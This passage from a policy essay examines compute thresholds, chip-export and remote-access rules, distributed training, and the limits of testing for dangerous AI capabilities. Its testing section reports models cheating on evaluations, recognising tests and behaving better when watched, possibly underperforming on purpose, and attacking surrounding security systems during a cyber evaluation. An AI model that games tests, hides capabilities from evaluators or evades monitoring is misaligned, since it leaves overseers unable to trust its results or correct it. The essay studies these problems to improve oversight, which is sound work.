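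Suppose one developer trains with 10^26 FLOP and another with 10^24, and g is 10. After two years, the smaller developer can match the larger one's original model. By then, the larger developer has reached a level that would originally have taken 10^28 FLOP. If a new danger appears only at that level, the larger developer will encounter it first. The lead may be wider in practice, because the biggest companies have increased their spending faster than others and keep many of their discoveries secret.

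This is a good argument for watching the largest developers. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes a similar case for thresholds, observing that frontier language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. But Pilz and colleagues claim only that overseeing large developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". A company can also be the first to create a dangerous capability and not notice it until after release.

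The lead matters less if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the richest company now has almost no advantage at this task. Something similar could happen with a dangerous capability. Once a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, a much better model elsewhere does not make it safe.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, is much more negative, calling current thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. She ran the research lab of Cohere, an AI developer, which based its policy primer *The Limits of Thresholds* on her essay. Hooker shows that small models increasingly beat much larger ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters.

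These comparisons are weaker evidence against Pilz and colleagues than they appear. A model with few parameters can still use a lot of training compute if its developer trains it on a very large amount of data. Many of the smaller models are also newer, so they illustrate the access effect. To refute the argument about new dangers, Hooker would need cases in which a small training run reached an important general capability before any large one did.

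Hooker's other objections are harder to answer. Researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale, and she found that none of the policies she examined justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number. The policies also left out details of how to count FLOP, which gave developers loopholes. Even so, a rough threshold may be good enough if it triggers only a light requirement. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if a threshold only requires registration, setting it wrongly results in some unnecessary paperwork. A rule that prohibited releases would need much better evidence.

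The disagreement is partly about what a compute threshold is for. A threshold can help a regulator find models that may have new dangers, because those models probably come from large training runs. It is much worse for controlling known dangers, because the compute needed to reproduce them keeps falling. The invented statute uses one number for both purposes. Lawmakers could reasonably keep the threshold for registration and testing, and use other measures against dangers that testers have already found.

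### Signposts

The signpost suggested for the invented statute was a national laboratory finding a listed danger in a small model. This signpost would be clearest if the small model matched last year's frontier models on the same test. Repeating the test every few months on the best small models would show how fast the compute required for that danger is falling. The laboratory should record whether the small model learned from a larger one, because the larger model's developer might be able to prevent such learning by limiting access.

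A comment on MIRI's post gives a precise example of such a signpost. In September 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, scored 65.9 on the capability index. The commenter predicted that a year later the smallest training run to reach 65 would use around 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about one-thirteenth as much. The forecast included a range and depended on the index behaving consistently for a year. A regulator could write similar forecasts for dangerous capabilities and decide in advance what to do if the compute required fell faster than predicted.

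A rising share of compute spent on inference is a less clear signpost. Sastry and colleagues cite Google's estimate that inference used 60% of its machine-learning energy each year from 2019 to 2021, and estimates of 80% to 90% from Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business. These figures predate current reasoning models, so a high share may simply mean that a service has many users. It would be more informative to track how much compute developers use per task and how much a model's score on a dangerous-capability test improves when testers give it 100 times more compute.

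### Hedges

Legislators can let a regulator change the threshold without passing a new law. The European Commission already has this power under the AI Act, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which recommends quick revisions. Falling compute requirements are a reason to lower the threshold, but a regulator with limited staff might want to raise it, because *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that even fixed thresholds will cover many more models. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26.

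Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a certain percentile of each year's models, together with an index of several risk measures. The percentile would keep the workload manageable and follow the frontier, where new dangers are most likely. However, it would stop covering last year's dangerous models as larger ones appeared. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) suggests more research on "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better algorithms. This would address the problem more directly, but the regulator would need to estimate g, and published estimates differ by a factor of 20.

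A capability-based trigger covers a model because of what it can do. The EU AI Act allows this alongside its compute threshold by permitting classification using "indicators and benchmarks", as Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains. A model distilled from a larger one to stay just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold might therefore still be covered. The trigger works only if someone tests the smaller model and the test is good enough. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues for compute as the main threshold because tests cannot account for every risk an advanced system might pose. Using both seems better than relying on either alone, since a large training run can prompt scrutiny before anyone knows which danger to test for.

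Regulators could also monitor inference. Ord considers adding inference compute to the threshold, but then the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another, depending on how they used it. He instead suggests a lower threshold, for example 10^24 FLOP, for models that a developer has trained to benefit from large amounts of inference. This would be easier to apply but would still complicate the rule.

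Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference and found that the technology needed for 15 of them was already in commercial use, but none was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. The ratings are for models run by major commercial providers, so they do not apply to someone running an open-weight model on their own hardware. Fine-tuning, which is further training by a user, can also remove safeguards built into a model. Monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy much more than recording a large training run does.

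Some dangerous capabilities will spread despite these measures, but governments may have time to prepare. A smaller developer with 1/R of the leader's compute catches up on a given capability after log R / log g years. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute therefore takes about four years at g = 3, two years at g = 10 and just over one year at g = 60. This delay is shorter if the smaller developer increases its spending, and it disappears if the leader publishes the model's weights or a thief steals them.

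Pilz and colleagues recommend requiring large developers to share what they learn about dangerous capabilities, so that governments can use this time well. A leading model could find flaws in widely used software, and engineers could fix them before weaker models could exploit them. Governments could also require companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. Defence may be much harder in biology, where even an excellent model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped to design. Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to restrict the spread of capabilities that are this hard to defend against.

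## Can regulators see who is using large amounts of compute?

Even if dangerous AI keeps needing a lot of compute, regulators might not know who is using it. An inspector can easily count chips if they know which building to visit, but inspecting the chips won't reveal who is renting them from another country. A regulator therefore has to find out where the chips are, who controls them and, for some rules, what they are being used for.

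### What customer checks and cluster reports assume

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules work only for developers that rent computing power from a cloud provider, because a developer with its own data centre has no provider to identify it. The provider has to find the real customer behind the name on the contract, which may belong to a reseller or a foreign subsidiary. If the rules apply only to certain uses, such as training a large model, the provider also has to know what the customer is using the computing power for.

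Cluster reporting requires the owner of a large group of connected chips to tell the government about it. This covers developers that own their chips, but assumes that a large training run happens in one large cluster. If a developer spread a run over many small sites, each site might be too small to require reporting. Someone other than the owner may also be using the cluster.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report the location and computing power of any cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. That takes roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. The order counted only machines in a single data centre, so its legal definition of a cluster relied on the assumption that training happens in one place.

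In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI and ended its requirement to report large computing clusters.

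### The November 2026 remote-access rule

For years, US export controls did not cover renting out computing power. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to an opinion that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, issued in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014. Data centres serving Chinese customers helped make Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand leading importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Import figures showed where the chips arrived, but not who used them.

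The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is meant to make suppliers find out who is using large amounts of compute. It applies when a data centre outside the United States gives companies from China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes access to chips with an aggregate "total processing performance" (TPP) of more than 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so National Law Review calculates that 758 of them exceed the limit. For Nvidia's newer B200 chips, 334 would exceed it.

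Suppose a data centre in Spain orders 800 H100s, with a combined TPP of about 12.7 million. The seller needs an export licence if it knows that a Chinese company will have access to all 800. Splitting the chips equally between two sites would make no difference if the sites were "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as separate sites that operate as a single pooled resource. The seller would also need a licence if it knew that the data centre's customer was a French company using the chips to train a model for a Chinese one.

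Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" of a prohibited use includes awareness of a high probability of one. The seller is expected to obtain details of the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone from the listed countries owns or controls a customer. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS treats this as a red flag. BIS presumes that the seller knew about a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the red flag before going ahead, so it is risky for sellers to avoid asking questions.

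If the Spanish data centre instead took on its Chinese customer a year after buying the chips, it would need a licence itself. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the data centre had no part in the original export. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, which is 90 days from 19 November 2026. BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027.

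Under one exception, data centres can provide computing power without a licence for systems that only recommend products or content, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement. To rely on this exception, a supplier has to know what the customer is running as well as who the customer is. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exception by saying that existing services of this kind will need a licence after 90 days.

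The rule could also fail in court. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of it, since the agency had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access. The House passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, in January, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law.

### What a customer could train at the limit

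The limit can be converted into training time. With 16-bit numbers, 12,000,000 TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they achieve 40% of their peak speed:

0.4 × 7.5 × 10^17 = 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second

Many chips run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which some developers use for much of their training. The table shows both cases.

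| Training run | Time with 16-bit numbers | Time with 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 39 days | 19 days |
| 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP (estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp) | 5 months | 2.4 months |
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 months | 6 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | 11 years | 5 years |

A developer would not want to wait 11 years, or probably even 13 months. Rahman (2026) calculates in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that at current rates of progress, a run is worth continuing for at most about 4.5 months, because a run started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. At the limit, 4.5 months is enough for about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP with 16-bit numbers or 7 × 10^24 with 8-bit numbers.

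The rule could therefore stop a Chinese company from quietly renting enough compute in one place to train a model at the current frontier, but not from renting enough for a model like DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. It is also a poor way to detect someone reproducing an older capability. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP will take 10^24 two years later, which is 39 days of computing at the rule's limit.

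The limit has one advantage over a training-compute threshold: it also covers inference, because it measures how much computing power a customer can use at once. A Chinese company that rented 5,000 H100s only to run a finished model would still exceed the limit.

However, the rule was written to protect a national advantage, and it leaves out many large users that a safety regulator would want to know about. A British or Indian company could rent 50,000 chips without triggering the rule, unless it was working for a company from a listed country. National Law Review notes that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States either, because nobody exports the chips installed there. The limit also applies separately to each data centre or linked group, so a provider may not know how much computing power its customer rents from unrelated companies.

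Suppliers hold most of the information about who is using large amounts of compute. BIS can ask for their records, but it does not regularly receive a list of large renters. The main exception covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of chips being diverted. Exports of advanced chips to these countries now need a licence, unless the recipient is American-owned. For exempt shipments, exporters must send BIS monthly reports listing the buyer, its ultimate parent company, the destination and the number of chips, as a second National Law Review (2026) article explains.

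Ownership checks depend on data centres giving accurate answers. The Singapore-based company Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. It is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Whatever investigators conclude, the case illustrates how hard it can be to track chips once an intermediary controls them. Katten advises data centres to write contracts that ban resale to restricted companies and reserve the right to audit customers and cut them off. These terms would help an honest data centre, but a dishonest one could choose not to enforce them.

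### Does training have to happen in one place?

Developers usually train a model at one site because the chips have to exchange data constantly over very fast connections. In distributed training, groups of chips at separate sites work more independently and combine their results less often, so slower connections between the sites may be enough.

A developer may have lawful reasons to split a training run across sites, such as being unable to get enough electricity at one. Rahman cites a 2025 study by Sevilla and Troynikov that found it technically feasible to connect 23 large data centres over 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable, with a total power draw of 10 gigawatts. A regulator could still see every site, but reports about individual clusters would not show that they were all training the same model.

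A developer trying to avoid regulation would be harder to find. Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, built a simulator to test whether such a developer could use many small sites to train a model that the law would otherwise cover. The simulator uses published experimental results to estimate how much efficiency a training run loses when it is split across sites. Rahman assumed a wealthy developer with ordinary internet connections and a government that was looking for hidden training. Each site was small enough to escape the strictest registration requirement Rahman found in the literature.

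The simulated runs passed the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold and the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's SB 53. The hardware cost tens of millions of dollars for the EU threshold and billions for California's. Training to 10^25 FLOP cost about three times as much as it would have at a single site. Rahman says these extra costs make distributed training unattractive today, but developers might accept them if regulation became a serious obstacle.

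Rahman also concludes, less convincingly, that these models could be as capable as current frontier models. The simulator's quality adjustment suggests that, at the largest scale, an efficient data centre could produce an equally good model with several times less compute. Part of the reason is that each small site has limited memory, so the developer has to train a smaller model than would be ideal. The largest ordinary runs have probably already passed 10^26 FLOP, so a hidden run might cross a legal threshold and still be well behind the frontier.

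The evidence at this scale is limited. The largest published run using this family of methods, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 200 times less than 10^26 FLOP. Most of the simulator's efficiency estimates come from even smaller experiments. Rahman says the extrapolations are generally pessimistic. He considers the exact numbers uncertain but thinks the finding that distributed runs can cross existing thresholds is robust.

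Some assumptions favour the developer. Rahman assumes that it has enough high-quality data and is willing to train for about two years. Training for that long would make sense only if an international agreement had greatly slowed AI progress, but Rahman finds that six months would still be enough to cross the thresholds. The developer would also have to buy the chips without attracting attention, which would be particularly hard if they cost billions of dollars.

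For now, it seems safer to assume that training happens in one place than that suppliers can trace their customers. Renting through a foreign data centre is already an established business, but nobody has publicly shown a distributed run near 10^25 FLOP. A strict law could give developers a reason to pay the extra cost of distributing a run. Cluster reporting is therefore more vulnerable under a treaty that bans large training runs than under a law that only requires developers to register them.

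### Signposts

The share of AI chips outside large, identified operators would be a useful signpost. Regulators could estimate it by comparing manufacturers' sales with the chips that known data centres report. Some difference is normal, because chips break, sit in warehouses or belong to universities and small businesses. If the share kept growing, it would suggest that cluster reports were missing more of the world's compute.

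Another signpost is the size of published training runs across separate sites. A run of 10^25 FLOP would be about 20 times larger than Covenant-72B and would remove much of the doubt about Rahman's extrapolations. It would matter most if the sites were small and had ordinary internet connections, since a run across a few huge data centres would provide little evidence about hidden training. Google and other large companies are continuing this research, but developers may not publish their best results, so this signpost could appear late.

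BIS could also count how often suppliers fail to find out who will use their chips. The remote-access rule already makes this a red flag for individual sales, but a total would show whether customer checks work in general. The number might rise at first simply because sellers had started asking. It would be more worrying if the number stayed high after data centres had spent a year improving their records.

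### Hedges

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and require owners to report when they sell or scrap it. Rahman considers this especially useful against distributed training, which needs more chips than an equally powerful run at one site. The registry would have to include most existing chips and new ones. Rahman also recommends registering smaller clusters according to their memory and computing power, since memory limits the size of the model they can train. Global News reports that senators have proposed making the Commerce Department track AI chips.

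Regulators could use location verification to check some of the registry's entries. A server at a known place sends a chip a coded challenge and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. This could reveal that a chip registered in Malaysia had left the region, but regulators would still need customer checks to detect someone in Beijing renting a chip that stayed in Malaysia.

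Power and import data can reveal sites whose owners do not report them. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could compare the two figures and investigate any data centre that used far more power than its declared chips needed. This works better for large sites. Based on Sastry and colleagues' figures, 758 H100s would draw only about one megawatt before cooling, well below the 10 megawatts above which BIS guidance from 2025 suggested closer scrutiny of data centres.

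Whistleblowers could report what these measures miss, because a large training run would stay hidden only if many of the people who bought the chips, maintained the sites and trained the model said nothing. The longer the run lasted, the more chances they would have to report it. Rahman recommends combining whistleblower programmes with a chip registry, inspections and ordinary intelligence work. Employees who fear losing their jobs may stay quiet unless a regulator has set up protections and a safe way to report before a suspicious run begins.

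## Would tests reveal a dangerous capability if it were there?

Once a regulator knows who is training large models, it can require them to test each model before release, as the invented statute does. A test that finds no danger is evidence of safety only if it would probably have found the danger had it been there.

### What a clean result is worth

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Let p be the probability, before testing, that a model has a dangerous capability, and let d be the probability that the test detects the capability if the model has it. If the test never raises a false alarm, the probability that a model is dangerous despite a clean result is

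p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose 20% of models are dangerous (p) and the test catches 80% of those (d). Out of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous, and the test catches 160 of them and misses 40. The 800 safe models also pass, so 40 of the 840 clean results are wrong, or about 5%. If d is only 40%, the test misses 120 dangerous models, and about 13% of the clean results are wrong.

Running more tests helps a lot if they fail for unrelated reasons. Three independent tests that each detect 40% of dangerous models would together miss only 22%. But suppose all three use the same prompting method, which never works on half of the dangerous models, and each test independently catches 80% of the other half. Each test still detects 40% of dangerous models by itself, but the three together miss just over half.

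| Tests passed | Dangerous models missed | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| One with 80% detection | 20% | 5% |
| One with 40% detection | 60% | 13% |
| Three with 40% detection, independent | 22% | 5% |
| Three with 40% detection, same flaw | 50% | 11% |

A hundred more tests with the same flaw would leave the risk at 11%. A regulator who wrongly treated the three tests as independent would estimate the risk at 5%.

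Nobody knows p or d precisely for a real model, but the example shows what a developer would have to demonstrate before a clean result could be strong evidence that the capability is absent.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

Developers' safety plans mostly follow the same routine, which Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe in *Declare and Justify*. Testers list the ways a model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer holds it back or adds safeguards. If it fails, the developer assumes it is unlikely to be dangerous.

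A model may also fail because the testers used it badly. In a companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), the same two MIRI researchers give an example from cybersecurity. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. Google's Project Naptime then gave the model better scaffolding, software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. The model then exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

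How much of a model's ability testers must draw out depends on who might cause the harm. For misuse, they only have to draw out more than attackers could. Developers can help by giving testers versions without safety training and letting them fine-tune the model. But this advantage disappears if someone publishes or steals the weights, and a hostile state may have better specialists than the testers. If the model might cause harm by acting on its own, testers would have to find the true limit of its abilities. Barnett and Thiergart know of no way to show that testers have found that limit.

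### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Testers can also get a result they cannot interpret. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

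The same method broke down in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. By cheating, it means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

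| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of METR's tasks |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. The first would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, while the last would put it far beyond both.

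METR nevertheless concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but reasoning from the trend is least reliable when a model departs from it, and those are the models that tests most need to catch.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI to compare early and late versions of a model from one experimental training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that the model's written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 2.0% of samples from the early version and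 20.6% from the late version.

The collaborators also showed that this awareness affects behaviour. OpenAI's o3 model took fewer covert actions, such as lying or sabotaging work, when it reasoned that it was being tested. A new training method had reduced o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, but some of that reduction may have come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

Counting written mentions probably understates awareness, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) instead asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts as tests or real use. Their main score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic,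 OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Because the models were asked directly, these scores don't measure whether they would consider the question unprompted. The real conversations also came from public sources and may not resemble a company's traffic.

Recognising a test affects a model's result only if the model then behaves differently. In the LessWrong forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes adding one line to a task to say that it belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of attempts with the line, down from 34% without it. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of peralice's own benchmark but still cheated on a separate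 programming task with exploitable flaws, so its good record on the benchmark may not apply elsewhere.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether six OpenAI models respected warnings. All six did worse in the test than in roughly comparable real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their results depended on what they guessed the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed correctly, but in only 22.8% when they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. An error in this direction would not make a clean result less trustworthy, but a regulator can't assume that errors will always be in this direction.

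These studies are about how models behave, whereas the invented statute is mainly about what they can do. Models might also deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, either on a person's instructions or without being told to. Anthropic acknowledges this in a risk report that Kumari describes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's overt misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would be more worried if later models seemed much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This inference is reasonable but awkward for developers, because a model that really had improved would look the same.

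### Benchmarks that models have outgrown

A benchmark is saturated when models score so highly that it no longer distinguishes between them. This can cause false alarms, because even safe models may exceed the danger threshold. If nearly every new model exceeds it, a developer can no longer use the benchmark to show that a particular model is safe and has to rely on other evidence.

The LessWrong post *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* reports that an experimental setup using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup on one task, where the threshold was 100-fold. According to the post, Anthropic then based its judgement about the model's autonomy mainly on an internal survey of 16 people. Nobody knows how likely such a survey is to detect a danger. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of the model, according to its *Scheming research* page.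 The LessWrong post attributes that decision to the model's high evaluation awareness.

Cybersecurity benchmarks have had a similar problem. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on a hacking exercise between August and November 2025. OpenAI's later model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that a model might have seen the test's content during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains. During the new test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Fresh tests help, but testers have to keep replacing them as new models are trained on newer data.

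On 7 August 2026, before it had finished testing, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines this level as the ability either to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a high-level goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It took this precaution because it was uncertain, without waiting for proof of danger.

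### Tests that stand in poorly for the real harm

Language models do very well on written biology tests, but someone making a virus also needs practical laboratory skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps with these. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. They had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

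Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

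The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks, because so few people finished. Its main result is therefore about as reassuring as a clean result from the 40% test in the example. The pooled estimate is more informative because it makes a very large benefit unlikely for these models and users.

The trial is much less informative about later models. The AI group struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models often suggested incorrect sequences and reagents. Hong and colleagues point to newer, biology-specific models that make far fewer such errors, and they warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Other obstacles may last longer. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some laboratory techniques are easier to learn by watching. The safest conclusion about later models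 is that a high score on a written test does not show how much a novice could achieve with their help in a laboratory. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with the newer models to find out.

### Lower bounds and declared assumptions

Evaluations are still useful, but they provide much better evidence for imposing restrictions than for lifting them. Barnett and Thiergart defend them as lower bounds, because a model that completes a task can do at least that much. When Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections in an expert-led test, OpenAI could conclude that stronger safeguards were necessary without knowing the test's detection rate.

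In *Declare and Justify*, they propose that developers who use a clean result as evidence of safety should publish the assumptions behind it and justify each one. For an existing model, the main assumptions are that:

- testers considered every relevant way of causing harm
- a model that could do the harmful task would also succeed at the proxy task
- testers drew out enough of the model's ability.

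Predicting the next model's safety requires further assumptions, for example that warning signs will appear well before the danger does. Outside experts would review the justifications. Regulation could then require a developer to halt development if the tests revealed an unacceptable danger or the justifications were inadequate.

Barnett and Thiergart present this as a practical transparency measure, but they also believe developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions. A strict regulator who agreed with them would have to stop most frontier development. People who want a pause may welcome that, but legislators who only wanted better testing would be voting for much more than they intended.

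*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) offers a more flexible version, called a Validity Case. A developer would have to support its claim and limit its use to what the evidence justifies. The evidence required would depend on how severe and reversible an error would be, and on the available alternatives. This seems more workable, but it gives the assessor considerable discretion.

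The invented statute could require a developer to estimate each test's detection rate and explain the estimate. One way to get evidence would be to train a known capability into a model, conceal it, and see whether independent testers could find it. A team that missed the planted capability would have little basis for claiming an 80% detection rate, though finding it would not prove that the team could find an unfamiliar danger.

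### Signposts

The most direct signpost is a dangerous capability that the tests missed and someone discovered after release. A national laboratory could look for such capabilities by retesting old models whenever someone invents a better way to draw out their abilities. Project Naptime's results with GPT-4 Turbo would have counted as this kind of signpost.

Incidents can also show what testers failed to consider. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra never tried it.

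Growing test recognition is an earlier warning, if testers measure it the same way each time. Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026). Testers should also measure how awareness affects behaviour. Anthropic reported signs that it had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no indication of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Running the same task with and without a hint that it is a test, as peralice did, would help show this.

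A developer's move from "ruled out" to "cannot rule out" is easy to observe but may come too late. OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical on 1 September, 25 days after announcing that it could not rule this out. It released the model two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). A company can respond in less than four weeks if it has already planned what to do, but a legislature cannot.

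### Hedges

A safety margin means acting well before a test shows the full danger. The margin has to allow for abilities that testers failed to draw out and for progress before the next test. The rise in OpenAI's scores from 27% to 76% in about three months suggests a margin of a few percentage points would be too small. Barnett and Thiergart recommend setting these limits in advance and keeping to them, because a developer that has just crossed one has strong reasons to argue that the test was unreliable. But wide margins will also restrict some harmless models.

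Under precautionary classification, a developer applies the safeguards for a dangerous model before confirming that it has one. Axios reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach "High" cyber capability, the level below "Critical". This approach protects against dangerous capabilities that tests miss, but only if the safeguards work. It also inconveniences legitimate users. OpenAI expected its initial safeguards for Astra to interrupt some defensive security work.

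Outside testers can find more with deeper access. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual guardrails and let METR read the model's raw reasoning. METR still thinks a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot show whether models are learning to evade a company's monitoring, because finding that out requires deep access to internal systems. METR was also not fully independent, because OpenAI had the right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, although METR says it did not have to change any. A law could give testers the access they need and the right to publish their conclusions without the developer's approval.

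Monitoring a model in use is a useful second check because real tasks do not look like tests. OpenAI's monitors examine Astra's reasoning and actions, and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. They can catch a danger that every earlier test missed, but perhaps only after the model has begun to act, and they do not cover open-weight or stolen models.

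## Is there a single moment of release at which to test?

The invented statute requires developers to test a model before release. This assumes that serious harm comes only after release and that the model people use is much the same as the one the developer tested.

Governments require companies to test medicines and aircraft after the product is finished and before it launches. A drug company settles on a formula, runs trials and starts selling once a regulator approves the results. An aircraft maker needs a certificate for its design before airlines can carry passengers in the plane. Unlike a medicine, an AI model can do a lot of work inside the company that built it before release, and it can become more capable afterwards.

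### Which laws depend on release

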